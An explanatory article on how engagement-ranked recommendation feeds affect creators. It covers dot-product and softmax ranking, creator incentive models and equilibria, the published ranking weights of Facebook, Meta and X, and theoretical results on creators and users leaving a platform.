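# How Recommendation Feeds Built Around User Engagement Shape What Creators Make and Whether They Stay

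## What is a user-centric feed, and what do creators want from it?

A recommendation feed is the stream of posts or videos that a социal platform such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X assembles separately for each user. Creators supply the material, and a recommendation algorithm selects the few items each user sees from the millions available. Platforms sell advertising against the time people spend, so it is natural for them to rank items by predicted engagement, which is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a user is to like, reply to, share or keep watching an item. A feed is user-centric when it shows each user the items that score highest for that user, without considering creators' interests.

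Creators matter because the platform does not employ them. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) reports that more than five billion people spend over two hours a day on user-generated content, and that TikTok alone receives roughly 34 million new videos a day. Much of this content comes from independent people. A newspaper editor can commission an article, but a platform mostly has to influence its creators through the audience it sends them. The ranking therefore determines what users watch now and also affects what creators find worth making later.

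### Users and posts as vectors

To compare a person with a video, a platform turns each into a list of numbers of the same length, called a vector. In theoretical models the numbers have plain meanings. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets each position stand for a topic, such as politics or sports, or for an attribute, such as truthfulness or political leaning. The user's number in that position is how much she cares about it, and the creator's number is how well his content serves it. In working systems, nobody assigns the meanings because the numbers come from training on past behaviour, and engineers call the resulting vector an embedding. Google's *Candidate generation overview* explains that YouTube videos usually watched by the same people end up close together.

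Recommenders usually score a match with the dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) describes a video recommender at Meta that learns its vectors this way. One neural network encodes the user and another encodes the video (hence the name "two-tower" model), and training on records such as likes adjusts both networks until a video that the user liked outscores the other videos in the same batch of data. According to *BACH* (2026), a paper on such models, the system computes the user's vector at the time of use and searches an index of precomputed item vectors for the K items with the largest dot products, which is called top-K recommendation.

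Suppose each vector has two positions, sports and travel. A user who likes sports a little more than travel has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Creator A posts only sports, (1, 0). Creator B posts only travel, (0, 1). Creator C films sporting trips abroad, (0.6, 0.8). A's score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, B's is 0.6, and C's is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. With K = 1, the user sees C. With K = 2, she sees C and A, and B gets nothing from her.

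All four vectors here have length 1, so the score depends only on how closely their directions agree. If two vectors point in the same direction, the longer one scores higher. Google warns that popular items tend to acquire long vectors and can dominate the recommendations. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the direction of a creator's vector to represent genre and its length to represent quality. If creator A doubled the quality of the sports videos, to (2, 0), A's score with our user would be 1.6, well ahead of C's, even though A makes no travel content.

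In real systems, retrieval by dot product is only the first stage of recommendation, and some companies now use more than a dot product even there. Fu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Retrieval Scaling with Hierarchical Indexing for Large Scale Recommendation*, report that the model which retrieves advertisements for Facebook and Instagram goes "beyond a single dot product", with a separate module for features of each user–item pair. The theoretical case for ranking by score still holds, since it works with any number attached to each pair.

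### The user-centric rule and softmax ranking

Each user i has a vector uᵢ, and each creator j has a vector cⱼ. The user-centric algorithm gives user i the K creators with the largest values of uᵢ·cⱼ. Huttenlocher and colleagues reapply this rule at every time step to the creators still on the platform. They say it resembles the algorithms of Facebook and X, which readers can check against the companies' published formulas.

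The rule does not depend on how many other users creator j already has, so when K = 1, a creator who is every user's second choice gets no audience, however small the gap between first and second.

Softmax ranking is less abrupt. User i sees creator j with probability

exp(β uᵢ·cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β uᵢ·cₖ),

where the sum runs over all creators and β is the sharpness. At β = 0 every creator has an equal chance. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best match, and in the limit softmax becomes top-1 recommendation. For the user and the three creators above, the shares come out as follows.

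| Sharpness β | C (score 0.96) | A (score 0.80) | B (score 0.60) | Average score of what the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 39% | 33% | 27% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 81% | 16% | 2% | 0.93 |
| no limit (top-1) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.96 |

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, use the same formula with a "temperature" τ in place of sharpness, where τ = 1/β. They give several reasons why exposure might spread out like this. Items lower down a ranked list still get some views, platforms inject randomness on purpose in order to explore, and users do not always take the top suggestion. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, treat β as a dial that the platform can set separately for each user. (The letter is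 not standard. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' paper β describes the cost of making content.)

### Why the rule is right when supply is fixed

If the creators' vectors never change and nobody leaves, total engagement is a sum over users, and user i's list affects only user i's own term. Any number of people can watch the same video, so giving one user her favourite takes nothing from another. The platform can therefore maximise the total by maximising each term separately, which is what the user-centric rule does. Huttenlocher and colleagues write that no user needs "help" from other users to support her favourite creator. Under the same assumptions, any softening of the rule makes the user's matches worse without any benefit to her. In the table, moving from top-1 to β = 10 lowers her match quality by 0.03 points.

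The argument assumes that the scores are accurate, that engagement is a fair measure of what users get from the feed, and that the catalogue doesn't change in response to the ranking. The last assumption can fail because the ranking determines each creator's audience. If creators use the size or makeup of that audience to decide what to make, how much to make, or whether to continue, then the vectors cⱼ depend on the rule and the terms of the sum are no longer separate. One user's views help support the production of a video that another user wants. A rule that is optimal for today's catalogue can then lead to a worse catalogue later, and giving some users slightly worse recommendations now may leave users as a group better off.

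How much this matters depends on what creators are after.

### What creators want

The simplest assumption is that creators want to be seen. Hron and colleagues assume each creator maximises exposure, the share of all user attention that reaches them. Huttenlocher and colleagues count the users to whom the platform assigns each creator. They explicitly state that creators in their model do not care how much those users enjoy the content, so a creator would prefer a thousand indifferent viewers to two hundred devoted ones.

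Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, reward creators for engagement instead. A creator's payoff is the total benefit users get from choosing that creator's content. They cite revenue-sharing schemes that pay in proportion to satisfaction or engagement, but acknowledge that platforms also use exposure as a metric. The choice between engagement and exposure can change which content gets made, as the two-creator example further on shows.

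Both measures matter to creators because they can bring money and recognition. Chen and colleagues combine these rewards in one function. A creator who receives attention X and spends effort e gets a net benefit of u(X) − e, where u rises with X and covers sponsorships, private advertising deals, sales during live streams, social influence, career advancement and psychological satisfaction.

The market-research firm EMARKETER forecasts in its *FAQ on the creator economy* that creators will earn 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content, 24.4% from platform payouts and 8.2% from affiliate marketing, where a creator earns a commission on sales. On the same page, it puts total social media creator revenue at $20.6 billion, which would make the three parts worth about $12.2 billion, $5.0 billion and $1.7 billion. The FAQ doesn't specify a country for the shares, but Chen and colleagues,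 who cite them, describe them as US figures. That reading is plausible because the trade outlet Net Influencer reports a similar EMARKETER forecast, from February 2026, of $21.1 billion for US creators.

These forecasts combine all creators, so they probably describe mainly the minority who earn significant income. Hron and colleagues note that most YouTube creators earn no significant income, while a few popular, high-earning ones draw most of the traffic. The split still helps explain creators' incentives, since brands supply well over half of the money and the platform's own payments supply about a quarter. A platform that pays a creator nothing can therefore still affect that creator's income considerably, because the creator sells sponsors access to the audience the platform sends.

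Other creators must be rewarded by something other than money. Toubia and Stephen (2013), in *Intrinsic vs. Image-Related Utility in Social Media*, studied Twitter users who made no money from posting and separated their enjoyment of posting from their wish to look good to others. They could tell the two motives apart because each implies a different effect of gaining followers on how much people post. Chen and colleagues cite the work as evidence that image is a significant motive. Srinivasan (2023), using data on two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok, found that people more than double their rate of posting for a month after a post goes viral, though these platforms offer most users no financial incentive. It therefore seems reasonable to model creators as seeking attention, even when it doesn't earn them money.

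### What creators can change

A creator can respond to the feed by changing the topic, quality or quantity of their work or, as a last resort, by leaving. Few models allow all four responses at once.

In Hron and colleagues' model, a video is a point on a sphere, and the creator chooses its topic while quality stays fixed. Jagadeesan and colleagues let creators choose quality too, represented by the length of the video's vector. A creator's payoff is the number of users they win minus a one-time production cost, which rises with that length. Raising quality improves a creator's chances with every user, but moving the genre towards one user may move it away from another.

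In Yao and colleagues' 2024 model, each creator stays in an established niche and decides only how much to produce. If two creators match a user equally well and one posts twice as often, the more frequent poster gets two thirds of that user's traffic. Cost limits volume, since each additional piece costs at least as much to make as the one before. Huttenlocher and colleagues fix topic, quality and volume, and let creators decide only whether to stay, which they do as long as their audience reaches a minimum size.

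### Nash equilibrium, with two creators

Each creator's audience depends on what the others do, so the best way to make these choices does too. The standard way to predict the outcome is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no creator gains by changing only their own. Formally, if xᵢ* is creator i's choice and x₋ᵢ* is everyone else's, then every creator i's payoff from xᵢ* must be at least as high as from any alternative xᵢ, with x₋ᵢ* held fixed.

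Yao and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a platform with many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts. To illustrate the equilibrium with invented numbers, suppose there are 80 sports fans, 20 travel fans and two equally good creators, who must each pick one topic. The platform shows each user the best match and splits ties evenly. Users watch only the topic they like, and creators measure success by how many people watch them. Each cell lists the first creator's audience first.

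| | Second creator posts sports | Second creator posts travel |
|---|---|---|
| **First creator posts sports** | 40, 40 | 80, 20 |
| **First creator posts travel** | 20, 80 | 10, 10 |

Users as a group do best when one creator posts sports and the other posts travel, because all 100 people then find something to watch. But the travel creator has 20 viewers and would get 40 by switching to sports, so they switch. Once both post sports, either one would drop from 40 viewers to 20 by going back to travel. Both posting sports is therefore the only equilibrium, and it leaves the 20 travel fans with nothing to watch. This happens even though the platform ranks the available posts perfectly at every step.

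The result depends on the numbers. With 60 sports fans and 40 travel fans, two sports creators would have 30 viewers each, and either could get 40 by moving to travel, so the equilibrium has one creator in each topic. The result also depends on whom creators count as viewers. If they count everyone the platform shows their video to, interested or not, two sports creators split all 100 users and have 50 each. Moving to travel would bring only 40, so both stay in sports and the travel fans again have no travel creator.

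That is a toy case, but Yao and colleagues proved a similar result in 2023. If creators compete for engagement, users choose with some randomness, and the platform shows each user the top K items, with K greater than one, then competition lowers user welfare by less than a small bound, which shrinks slowly as K grows. The pessimistic results they set out to overturn came from models where creators compete for exposure or users choose without any randomness.

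How well an equilibrium predicts creators' behaviour depends on the assumptions made about them. Hron and colleagues assume that creators are rational, know everything relevant and can place their content anywhere they like in the vector space. They concede that the last assumption is the least realistic, because a creator can edit a video but usually doesn't know how the edit will move its embedding. They argue that successful YouTubers have detailed analytics, watch their competitors and learn by trial and error, so over time they may behave roughly as if they knew.

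There may also be no stable set of choices. Hron and colleagues construct cases in which, if each creator settles on a single kind of video, at least one of them always has a reason to switch. They prove that an equilibrium always exists if creators can mix, for instance by dividing their output among several kinds of video in fixed proportions. The 2024 game about posting volume has exactly one equilibrium for any setting of the sharpness dial, and creators reach it if they adjust their output by any of several standard learning rules.

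## Do large social networks rank by predicted engagement alone?

Material published by Facebook and Twitter (now X) shows that each feed is based on a score that combines predictions about one user and one post. This is close to the assumption in modelling papers that have called these feeds "entirely user-centric". But both companies also adjust the ranking in ways the models don't include, and a few of these adjustments take account of the people who post.

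### Facebook's score in 2021

Facebook described its ranking in a 2021 engineering post, *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm*. When a user opens the app, the system collects every post that their friends, Groups and Pages have shared since their last login. It adds posts from earlier sessions that the user never saw, and it may bring back one they have seen if their friends have since started a conversation under it. The average user has more than 1,000 candidate posts a day.

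A lightweight model cuts the list to about 500, a step Facebook calls pass 0. In pass 1, larger neural networks predict how likely Juan is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The system then combines the predictions into one score:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ,

where Y₁ might be the probability of a like and w₁ the weight Facebook gives to likes. It scores every post independently and sorts the list by V. Pass 2 looks at the sorted list as a whole and applies rules about variety, for instance to stop several videos from appearing one after another.

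Facebook uses surveys to help set the weights. It asks people whether a post was worth their time or an interaction was meaningful, and gives more weight to the actions associated with a yes. The weights can also differ between people, since some users show approval with likes and others with comments. V is therefore an estimate of what a post is worth to Juan, based on his likely engagement.

Every term in the sum still concerns Juan. If V replaces the dot product uᵢ·cⱼ, pass 1 is the user-centric algorithm from the previous section. The formula has no term for what his friend Saanvi gains when he watches her morning run video, or for whether she will make another.

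Facebook's feed differs from the theoretical models more in which posts it considers than in how it ranks them. The models let the platform show any creator to any user, but in Facebook's 2021 account, the feed considered only posts from people, Groups and Pages that Juan, the example user, had already connected with. He could see a post from an unfamiliar creator only if one of those connections shared it.

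### Meta's prediction about Page owners

Meta, Facebook's parent company, now maintains a transparency page on how Feed ranks this "connected" content. The outline resembles the 2021 version. Meta gathers the inventory, considers thousands of signals, makes predictions, and combines them into a relevance score. It then mixes in recommended posts from accounts the user does not follow, and finally adds advertisements. Meta says it uses more than 100 prediction models and describes the main ones.

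One of Meta's models estimates how likely a user's interactions with a Page's post are to encourage the Page's administrator to share more content that the user will value. Meta lists it among the models it tends to use most. This is a clear exception to "entirely user-centric" ranking, because a post can rise in someone's feed partly for its effect on what a creator makes next.

The exception is narrow, though. As Meta describes it, the prediction covers Pages and counts only future posts that are valuable to the same user. Suppose Ana's comments help keep a small birdwatching Page going, and a thousand other people enjoy it. The prediction would include the later posts Ana will like but not those the other thousand will like, so it leaves out the same benefit to others that the user-centric rule does.

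Meta accounts for some effects on other users. Its models predict how many further comments or replies a post will attract if the user comments on it or shares it. These predictions cover activity around an existing post, not the supply of new posts.

Meta does not publish the weights, so readers cannot tell from the page how much any of this matters. The company says only that the importance of each prediction varies with the person and the type of content.

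### From Twitter's formula to X's code

Twitter, which published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, also ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. According to *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as 75. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the weight for reporting a post as about −369. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* approved of the heavy penalty on predicted negative feedback because users could improve their feeds by marking what they disliked, but warned that people might use the published formula to manipulate the ranking.

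Musk had promised to keep that code up to date. X never did, as Social Media Today pointed out when it published a new version in January 2026. This time, Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* (2026). VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported that developers who examined the January code found the weights missing.

X (2026) describes the whole process in the text that came with the May release. Candidate posts come from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a two-tower model that searches everyone else's posts using the dot product. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then uses the user's recent activity to predict the probability of various actions, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The final score is again a weighted sum, with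 negative weights for actions such as blocking.

X's engineers still set the weights for 22 user actions by hand, according to Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter that reviewed the May code. The transformer predicts which actions a user will probably take, and the weights determine how much each action counts. X wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, which may be true of the inputs but is not true of the objective.

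The transformer also scores each post without access to the other candidates. X says this keeps the scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. So up to this point, X's ranking has the form the theory assumes, with one number for each pair of user and post, regardless of which other posts are competing for the slot.

X published its ranking weights on 13 August. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carries a TechCrunch report, the release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, lists the weights. A repost counted for 1, and a reply or a quote post for 5. X has since changed some of the values.

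| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, because doubling every weight would double every score without changing their order. The main change is that the weight of a like has risen relative to almost every other weight. A copied link counted 40 times as much as a like in August and about 28 times as much in December. Even the penalty for "not interested", which has grown, fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times.

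### Scoring two posts

Suppose X is choosing between two posts for the same user. One is a landscape photo that she will probably like but has little reason to discuss. The other is a provocative argument about housing policy. The table below uses invented probabilities and the August weights, and it leaves out all other actions.

| Action (weight) | Photo: probability | Photo: contribution | Argument: probability | Argument: contribution |
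|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply (5) | 0.2% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Copy the link (20) | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report (−234) | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | **0.078** | | **0.137** |

The argument ranks well above the photo because of its predicted replies, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it and ten times as likely to report it. With December's higher weight for likes and the other three weights unchanged, the photo would score 0.098 and the argument 0.145, so the argument would still rank first, but by a smaller margin. For a different user, who is five times as likely as this one to report the argument, its score under the August weights drops to 0.043 and the photo ranks first.

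After the August release, many people divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day. According to Antipov, it says that each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take the action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Reports are on average more than 1,000 times rarer than likes, so a small weight would give them practically no influence. An action that is 1,000 times rarer than a like and has 468 times the weight contributes a little less than half as much to the score.

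In 2021, Facebook's engineers considered it an advantage of the linear formula that actions a person rarely takes have little effect on that person's feed, but X has chosen weights that partly undo this effect.

An organised group therefore can't sink a post through this formula simply by filing many reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed reading of the August code, notes that such reports could still affect how the model is trained, or affect moderation systems outside the formula.

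A creator who learns that a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like has a reason to write posts that provoke replies, and X has had to respond to people who do. According to VentureBeat, the company's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that replies no longer count towards revenue sharing, a change meant to discourage groups of accounts from replying to one another for money. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says a post labelled for replies gets no credit for predicted replies in the main feed. In the example, that would cut the argument's score from 0.137 to 0.037 and put the photo first. The public code does not include the final switch that would apply this rule, so the rule may or may not be in force.

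These measures show that X takes creators' behaviour into account, but they give no weight to creators' interests, because their purpose is to keep the predictions a useful guide to what users want.

Viewing time may soon matter more. In October Musk described new models that predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read to the end. However, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained the rollout or how much influence these predictions would have. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004. If X counts viewing time in plain seconds, ten predicted seconds add 0.04 to a post's score, nearly as much as the photo gets from likes.

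### What X does after adding up the score

X changes the order again once it has the weighted sums, and here the company departs furthest from the pure user-centric rule.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists multipliers that lower the scores of a creator's later posts in the same feed. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These multipliers fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of posts by that creator already counted, so no post loses more than three quarters of its score. If the person who posted the housing argument had three posts that all scored 0.137, the second would fall to 0.085 and the third to 0.060. The photo, at 0.078, would then rank above the third post.

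This rule gives users a more varied feed and gives creators who post less often a better chance against prolific ones. It also weakens the incentive to win attention by posting more, which is strong in Yao and colleagues' 2024 model. The rule brings X closer to Huttenlocher and colleagues' theoretical model, in which the platform shows each user K different creators rather than the K best posts, which could all come from one person.

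Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, so they need a weighted sum one third higher to rank equally with a post from a followed account. The same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. It presumably helps users, who chose whom to follow, and it certainly helps creators who already have followers, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Since the discount depends only on the relationship between one user and one creator, it could equally well be part of the score, and a feed that used it would still be user-centric.

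Mutual follows get different treatment. In July, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, reported, X began to favour posts by people who follow the user back. For original posts between such pairs, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20. If the user and the author of the housing argument followed each other, replies would contribute 0.40 to its score instead of 0.10. The boost does little for a post that the user is unlikely to answer. It should help people who talk among friends more than it helps a celebrity, who follows back hardly any of a very large audience. (X also published test results for this change, which belong with the experiments later on.)

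Another step compares the leading posts with one another and separates those that are too similar. X sets the balance between score and variety with a single number, which was 0.65 in August. At 1, score would decide almost everything. This step is meant to improve the feed for users, but it may also give more exposure to creators who cover something different from the rest.

X's cold-start rule helps creators the most, by giving new posts from small accounts a chance to be seen. The ordinary ranking might bury these posts because so few people have reacted to them. To qualify in August, a post had to be less than a day old, have been shown fewer than 1,000 times, and come from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers. The system could lift one such post in each feed of about 35 posts to around position 15 or 16.

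By early December, X had raised the follower limit to 50,000, narrowed the window to the first two hours or 200 views, and restricted the extra exposure to people who read the post's language. If X still lifts only one post per feed, the higher limit hurts beginners, who now compete for that place with accounts up to fifty times the old limit. The narrower window helps them, because each post holds the place for less time and more posts get a turn.

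In the short run the user's feed gets slightly worse, because a post that would have ranked lower takes a place in it. The creator gets an audience, and X learns whether people like the post, which may improve later recommendations for everyone. This is a form of exploration, one of the remedies that theorists propose for the loss of creators. However, X's version does not seem designed to keep creators from leaving. Whether a post qualifies depends on its age, its views and its author's follower count, with no estimate of whether the author is about to give up, so it does not help an established creator with 60,000 followers whose audience is collapsing.

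### TikTok and Instagram

Other large platforms have made statements about how they treat creators without publishing comparable code. In June 2020 TikTok said that an account's follower count and past successes did not directly factor into recommendations, but that accounts with more followers were likely to get more views. It also said its feed generally would not show two videos in a row by the same creator. In April 2024 Instagram announced that it would change its recommendations to give smaller creators a more equal chance. It would show eligible posts to a small audience, whether or not they followed the account, and then show the posts that did best to more people.

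In both descriptions, a new creator's video gets a trial, and how widely it is shown afterwards depends on how viewers respond. This does not guarantee every creator a minimum audience, which creators in the model by Huttenlocher and colleagues need in order to stay. Both statements are several years old, and neither includes numbers that an outsider could check.

### What published code can't show

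X's releases are far more specific than anything Meta has published, but nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code is what runs the feed. Several Slashdot readers raised this objection as soon as the August release appeared. *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026) reports that Musk had already promised in July to open all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the running system. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

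Even an exact copy of the ranking code would leave out a good deal. Some cold-start settings depend on a user's experimental group, as Antipov notes, so there may be no single rule for everyone. X has released the code that trains its ranking model, along with synthetic data and smaller configurations. These are enough to study the mechanism, but they don't reveal the probability that the full model, trained on real users' behaviour, would assign to a particular person liking a particular post. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, which discussed an earlier release, doubted that part of the code could settle the long-running accusations that X favours Musk's own posts, partly because the Grok model's role in the ranking was unclear.

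Creators' reach also depends on filters that operate apart from the score. Antipov describes spam labels that remove a post from strangers' recommendations but leave it visible to the creator's followers. The creator gets the usual reactions from followers but no new viewers, and has no obvious way to tell whether the post was labeled or just dull. X has begun testing a tool, Under the Hood, that lets some active users download a summary of the labels applied to their account and posts over the past month. Together with the public weights, this tool brings creators on X somewhat closer than they were a year ago to the well-informed competitors in Hron and colleagues' model.

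The weights also aren't enough to determine how much exposure small creators receive. That depends on the probabilities the model assigns across millions of users, on how many eligible posts compete for each cold-start place, and on how far down the feed people scroll, since a user who stops at position 10 never sees the post at position 16.

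## When does a user-centric feed drive creators away?

X's published ranking doesn't guarantee creators enough viewers to make posting worthwhile. In the model by Huttenlocher and colleagues, where both users and creators can quit, a platform that ranks purely for users can lose creators it could have kept with little sacrifice, and in the worst cases everyone leaves.

### The model

The platform starts with a fixed set of users and creators. Each has a vector of length 1 with no negative entries. The platform knows all the vectors, and they never change. When user i sees creator j, the user's engagement is uᵢ·cⱼ, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. A perfect match scores 1, an angle of 30 degrees scores 0.87, 60 degrees scores 0.5, and 90 degrees scores 0.

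In each period the platform shows every user K different creators. Then everyone decides whether to stay.

- A user stays if she received K recommendations and her match with every one of them is at least ē.
- A creator stays if the platform showed his work to at least ā users.

Anyone who leaves is gone for good, and nobody new arrives. A single bad recommendation out of K is enough to lose a user.

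The paper compares the user-centric algorithm with a forward-looking one, which chooses recommendations to maximise average engagement per period over an infinite future. Since people can leave but not join, the platform must eventually settle into a group that nobody else wants to leave. Huttenlocher and colleagues call this a stable set, and it may be empty. The early periods don't affect the average over an infinite future, so the forward-looking algorithm achieves the same long-run average engagement as the best stable set. Finding that set can be computationally hard.

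### One viewer short

The paper's first example has two creators and six users, with K = 1, ā = 3 and ē = 0.5. Suppose one creator posts only travel and the other only sports. Two users like only travel and three like only sports. The sixth, Maya, likes both but prefers sports. Her match is 0.87 with the sports creator and 0.5 with the travel creator.

The user-centric algorithm shows Maya sports. Total engagement is 5.87, the most the platform can get in one period, but the travel creator has only two viewers and quits. In the second period the platform has only sports to show the travel fans, who get nothing from it and leave. The sports creator and his four viewers stay indefinitely.

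If the platform shows Maya travel instead, both creators have three viewers and everyone stays.

| Period | User-centric: who leaves at the end | User-centric engagement | Forward-looking engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The travel creator | 5.87 | 5.5 |
| 2 | The two travel fans | 3.87 | 5.5 |
| 3 onwards | Nobody | 3.87 | 5.5 |

If the platform moves Maya, it loses 0.37 in the first period and gains 1.63 in every later one, so it is ahead by the end of the second. Even an impatient platform would move her, unless it valued each period at less than about a fifth of the one before.

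Maya is worse off, because her match stays at 0.5 instead of 0.87 for as long as she uses the platform. A match of 0.5 is only just enough to keep her. If she leaned any further towards sports, showing her travel would drive her away, and the best the platform could do would be to let the travel creator leave. The forward-looking algorithm can only keep a creator from leaving if some users are flexible enough to make up his audience.

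### How departures spread

In this example the losses stop after two periods. Huttenlocher and colleagues also construct a longer chain, in which creators and users leave one at a time. A small version has six creators, six users, K = 2 and ā = 2. The creators are 18 degrees apart along a quarter circle that runs from one topic to another. Each of users 1 to 5 is between the creator with the same number and the next creator, 6 degrees from the first and 12 from the second. User 6 is also between creators 5 and 6, but is 6 degrees from creator 6. Users accept a creator 24 degrees away but not one 30 degrees away.

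Creator 1 is at the end of the line, so only one user has him among her two best matches.

| Period | Who leaves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creator 1 | Only user 1 sees his work |
| 2 | User 1 | Her second recommendation is now creator 3, 30 degrees away |
| 3 | Creator 2 | With user 1 gone, only user 2 sees his work |
| 4 | User 2 | Her second recommendation is now creator 4, 30 degrees away |
| 5 to 8 | Creator 3, user 3, creator 4, user 4 | The same two reasons in turn |
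| 9 onwards | Nobody | Users 5 and 6 both watch creators 5 and 6 |

Under the user-centric algorithm, engagement falls from 11.84 to 3.95. The forward-looking algorithm avoids this by dividing the platform into three groups. Users 1 and 2 watch creators 1 and 2, users 3 and 4 watch creators 3 and 4, and the last two users watch the last two creators. Only users 2 and 4 get a worse match than before, and engagement stays at 11.71. The user-centric algorithm compares even worse on a longer line, because it always ends up with two users and two creators, however many it started with.

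Chains like this can occur only when K is at least 2. If each user sees only her favourite creator and is happy with him, any creator who survives the first period is safe, because his viewers have no reason to leave. When users see several creators, a user who leaves also withdraws her attention from creators she still liked, and one of them may then fall below his threshold.

Real cascades are harder to find. Huttenlocher and colleagues point to the singer Neil Young, who had 6 million monthly listeners on Spotify when he left in January 2022. They say that independent artists who had relied on his listeners then saw engagement fall. They present the next step, in which those artists' own fans lose interest too, only as something "not hard to believe". They also acknowledge that Young did not leave because of the recommendations, so his case can at most illustrate how a loss spreads once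 it has begun. (A study of the streaming site Twitch, which the field evidence further on includes, found that smaller creators of similar content cut back after a star left.)

### When everyone leaves

The user-centric algorithm can also leave a platform empty. The smallest clear case of the paper's second example has four creators and four users, with K = 3, ā = 3 and ē = 0.5. One creator posts travel, one posts sports, and two post an equal mix. One user likes only travel, one likes only sports, and two like both, with one leaning towards travel and the other towards sports.

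Every user's three best matches include both mixed creators. The third match is the travel creator for two users and the sports creator for the other two. Each specialist therefore has two viewers but needs three, so both quit. Only two creators remain, so no user can receive three recommendations, and all four users leave. Engagement falls from 10.42 to 6.69 and then to zero.

The forward-looking algorithm shows each of the two flexible users both specialists and one of the mixed creators. Each of the four creators then has three viewers, everyone stays, and engagement is 9.49 in every period.

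Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that such examples exist with arbitrarily many users and creators. The worst-case ratio of the user-centric algorithm's long-run engagement to the forward-looking algorithm's is therefore zero, so not even 1% can be guaranteed. This holds even when a better ranking could have kept every participant. The theorem does not establish how often such cases occur.

The collapse also depends on two strict rules. The first is that users leave if they get only two good recommendations instead of three. If two were enough, all four users would stay with the mixed creators, and engagement would hold at 6.69, about 70% of the forward-looking figure. Huttenlocher and colleagues acknowledge that the case may look degenerate, but they say that randomly generated platforms often collapse in the same way. They list a more flexible number of recommendations as future work.

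The second is that everyone decides at the same moment. Suppose the travel creator quits slightly before the sports creator does. The flexible user who had been watching travel now sees sports, which gives the sports creator the third viewer he needs. Only the user who likes nothing but travel leaves, and engagement settles at 7.64, about 81% of the forward-looking figure. The one-at-a-time chain in the previous example doesn't require simultaneous decisions, so it is a more believable explanation for a large loss.

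### Randomly generated platforms

Carefully arranged examples could be rare, so Huttenlocher and colleagues also studied platforms where user and creator vectors are drawn uniformly at random from all the directions the model allows. They averaged the ratio of the two algorithms' long-run engagement over the cases where the forward-looking algorithm keeps anyone on the platform.

Their first result is that the ratio tends to zero as the number of creators grows and the number of users stays fixed, because the user-centric algorithm spreads the audience too thinly. This can happen with just three creators in a version of the travel and sports example. Two users like only travel, two like only sports, and two are in between. K is 1 and each creator needs three viewers. Two creators are specialists and the third mixes both topics. The users in between slightly prefer the mixed creator to their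 nearest specialist, by 0.93 to 0.91. Each creator therefore gets two viewers, and all three quit at once. The platform could have kept both specialists and all six users by accepting an initial total score 0.04 lower than the 5.87 it started with.

With thousands of creators and a few users, every user has K creators who suit her almost perfectly, and hardly any two users share one. Each chosen creator then has a single viewer. (The result therefore needs a threshold of at least two viewers, a condition the paper doesn't state. If one viewer is enough, every creator who appears in someone's feed survives.)

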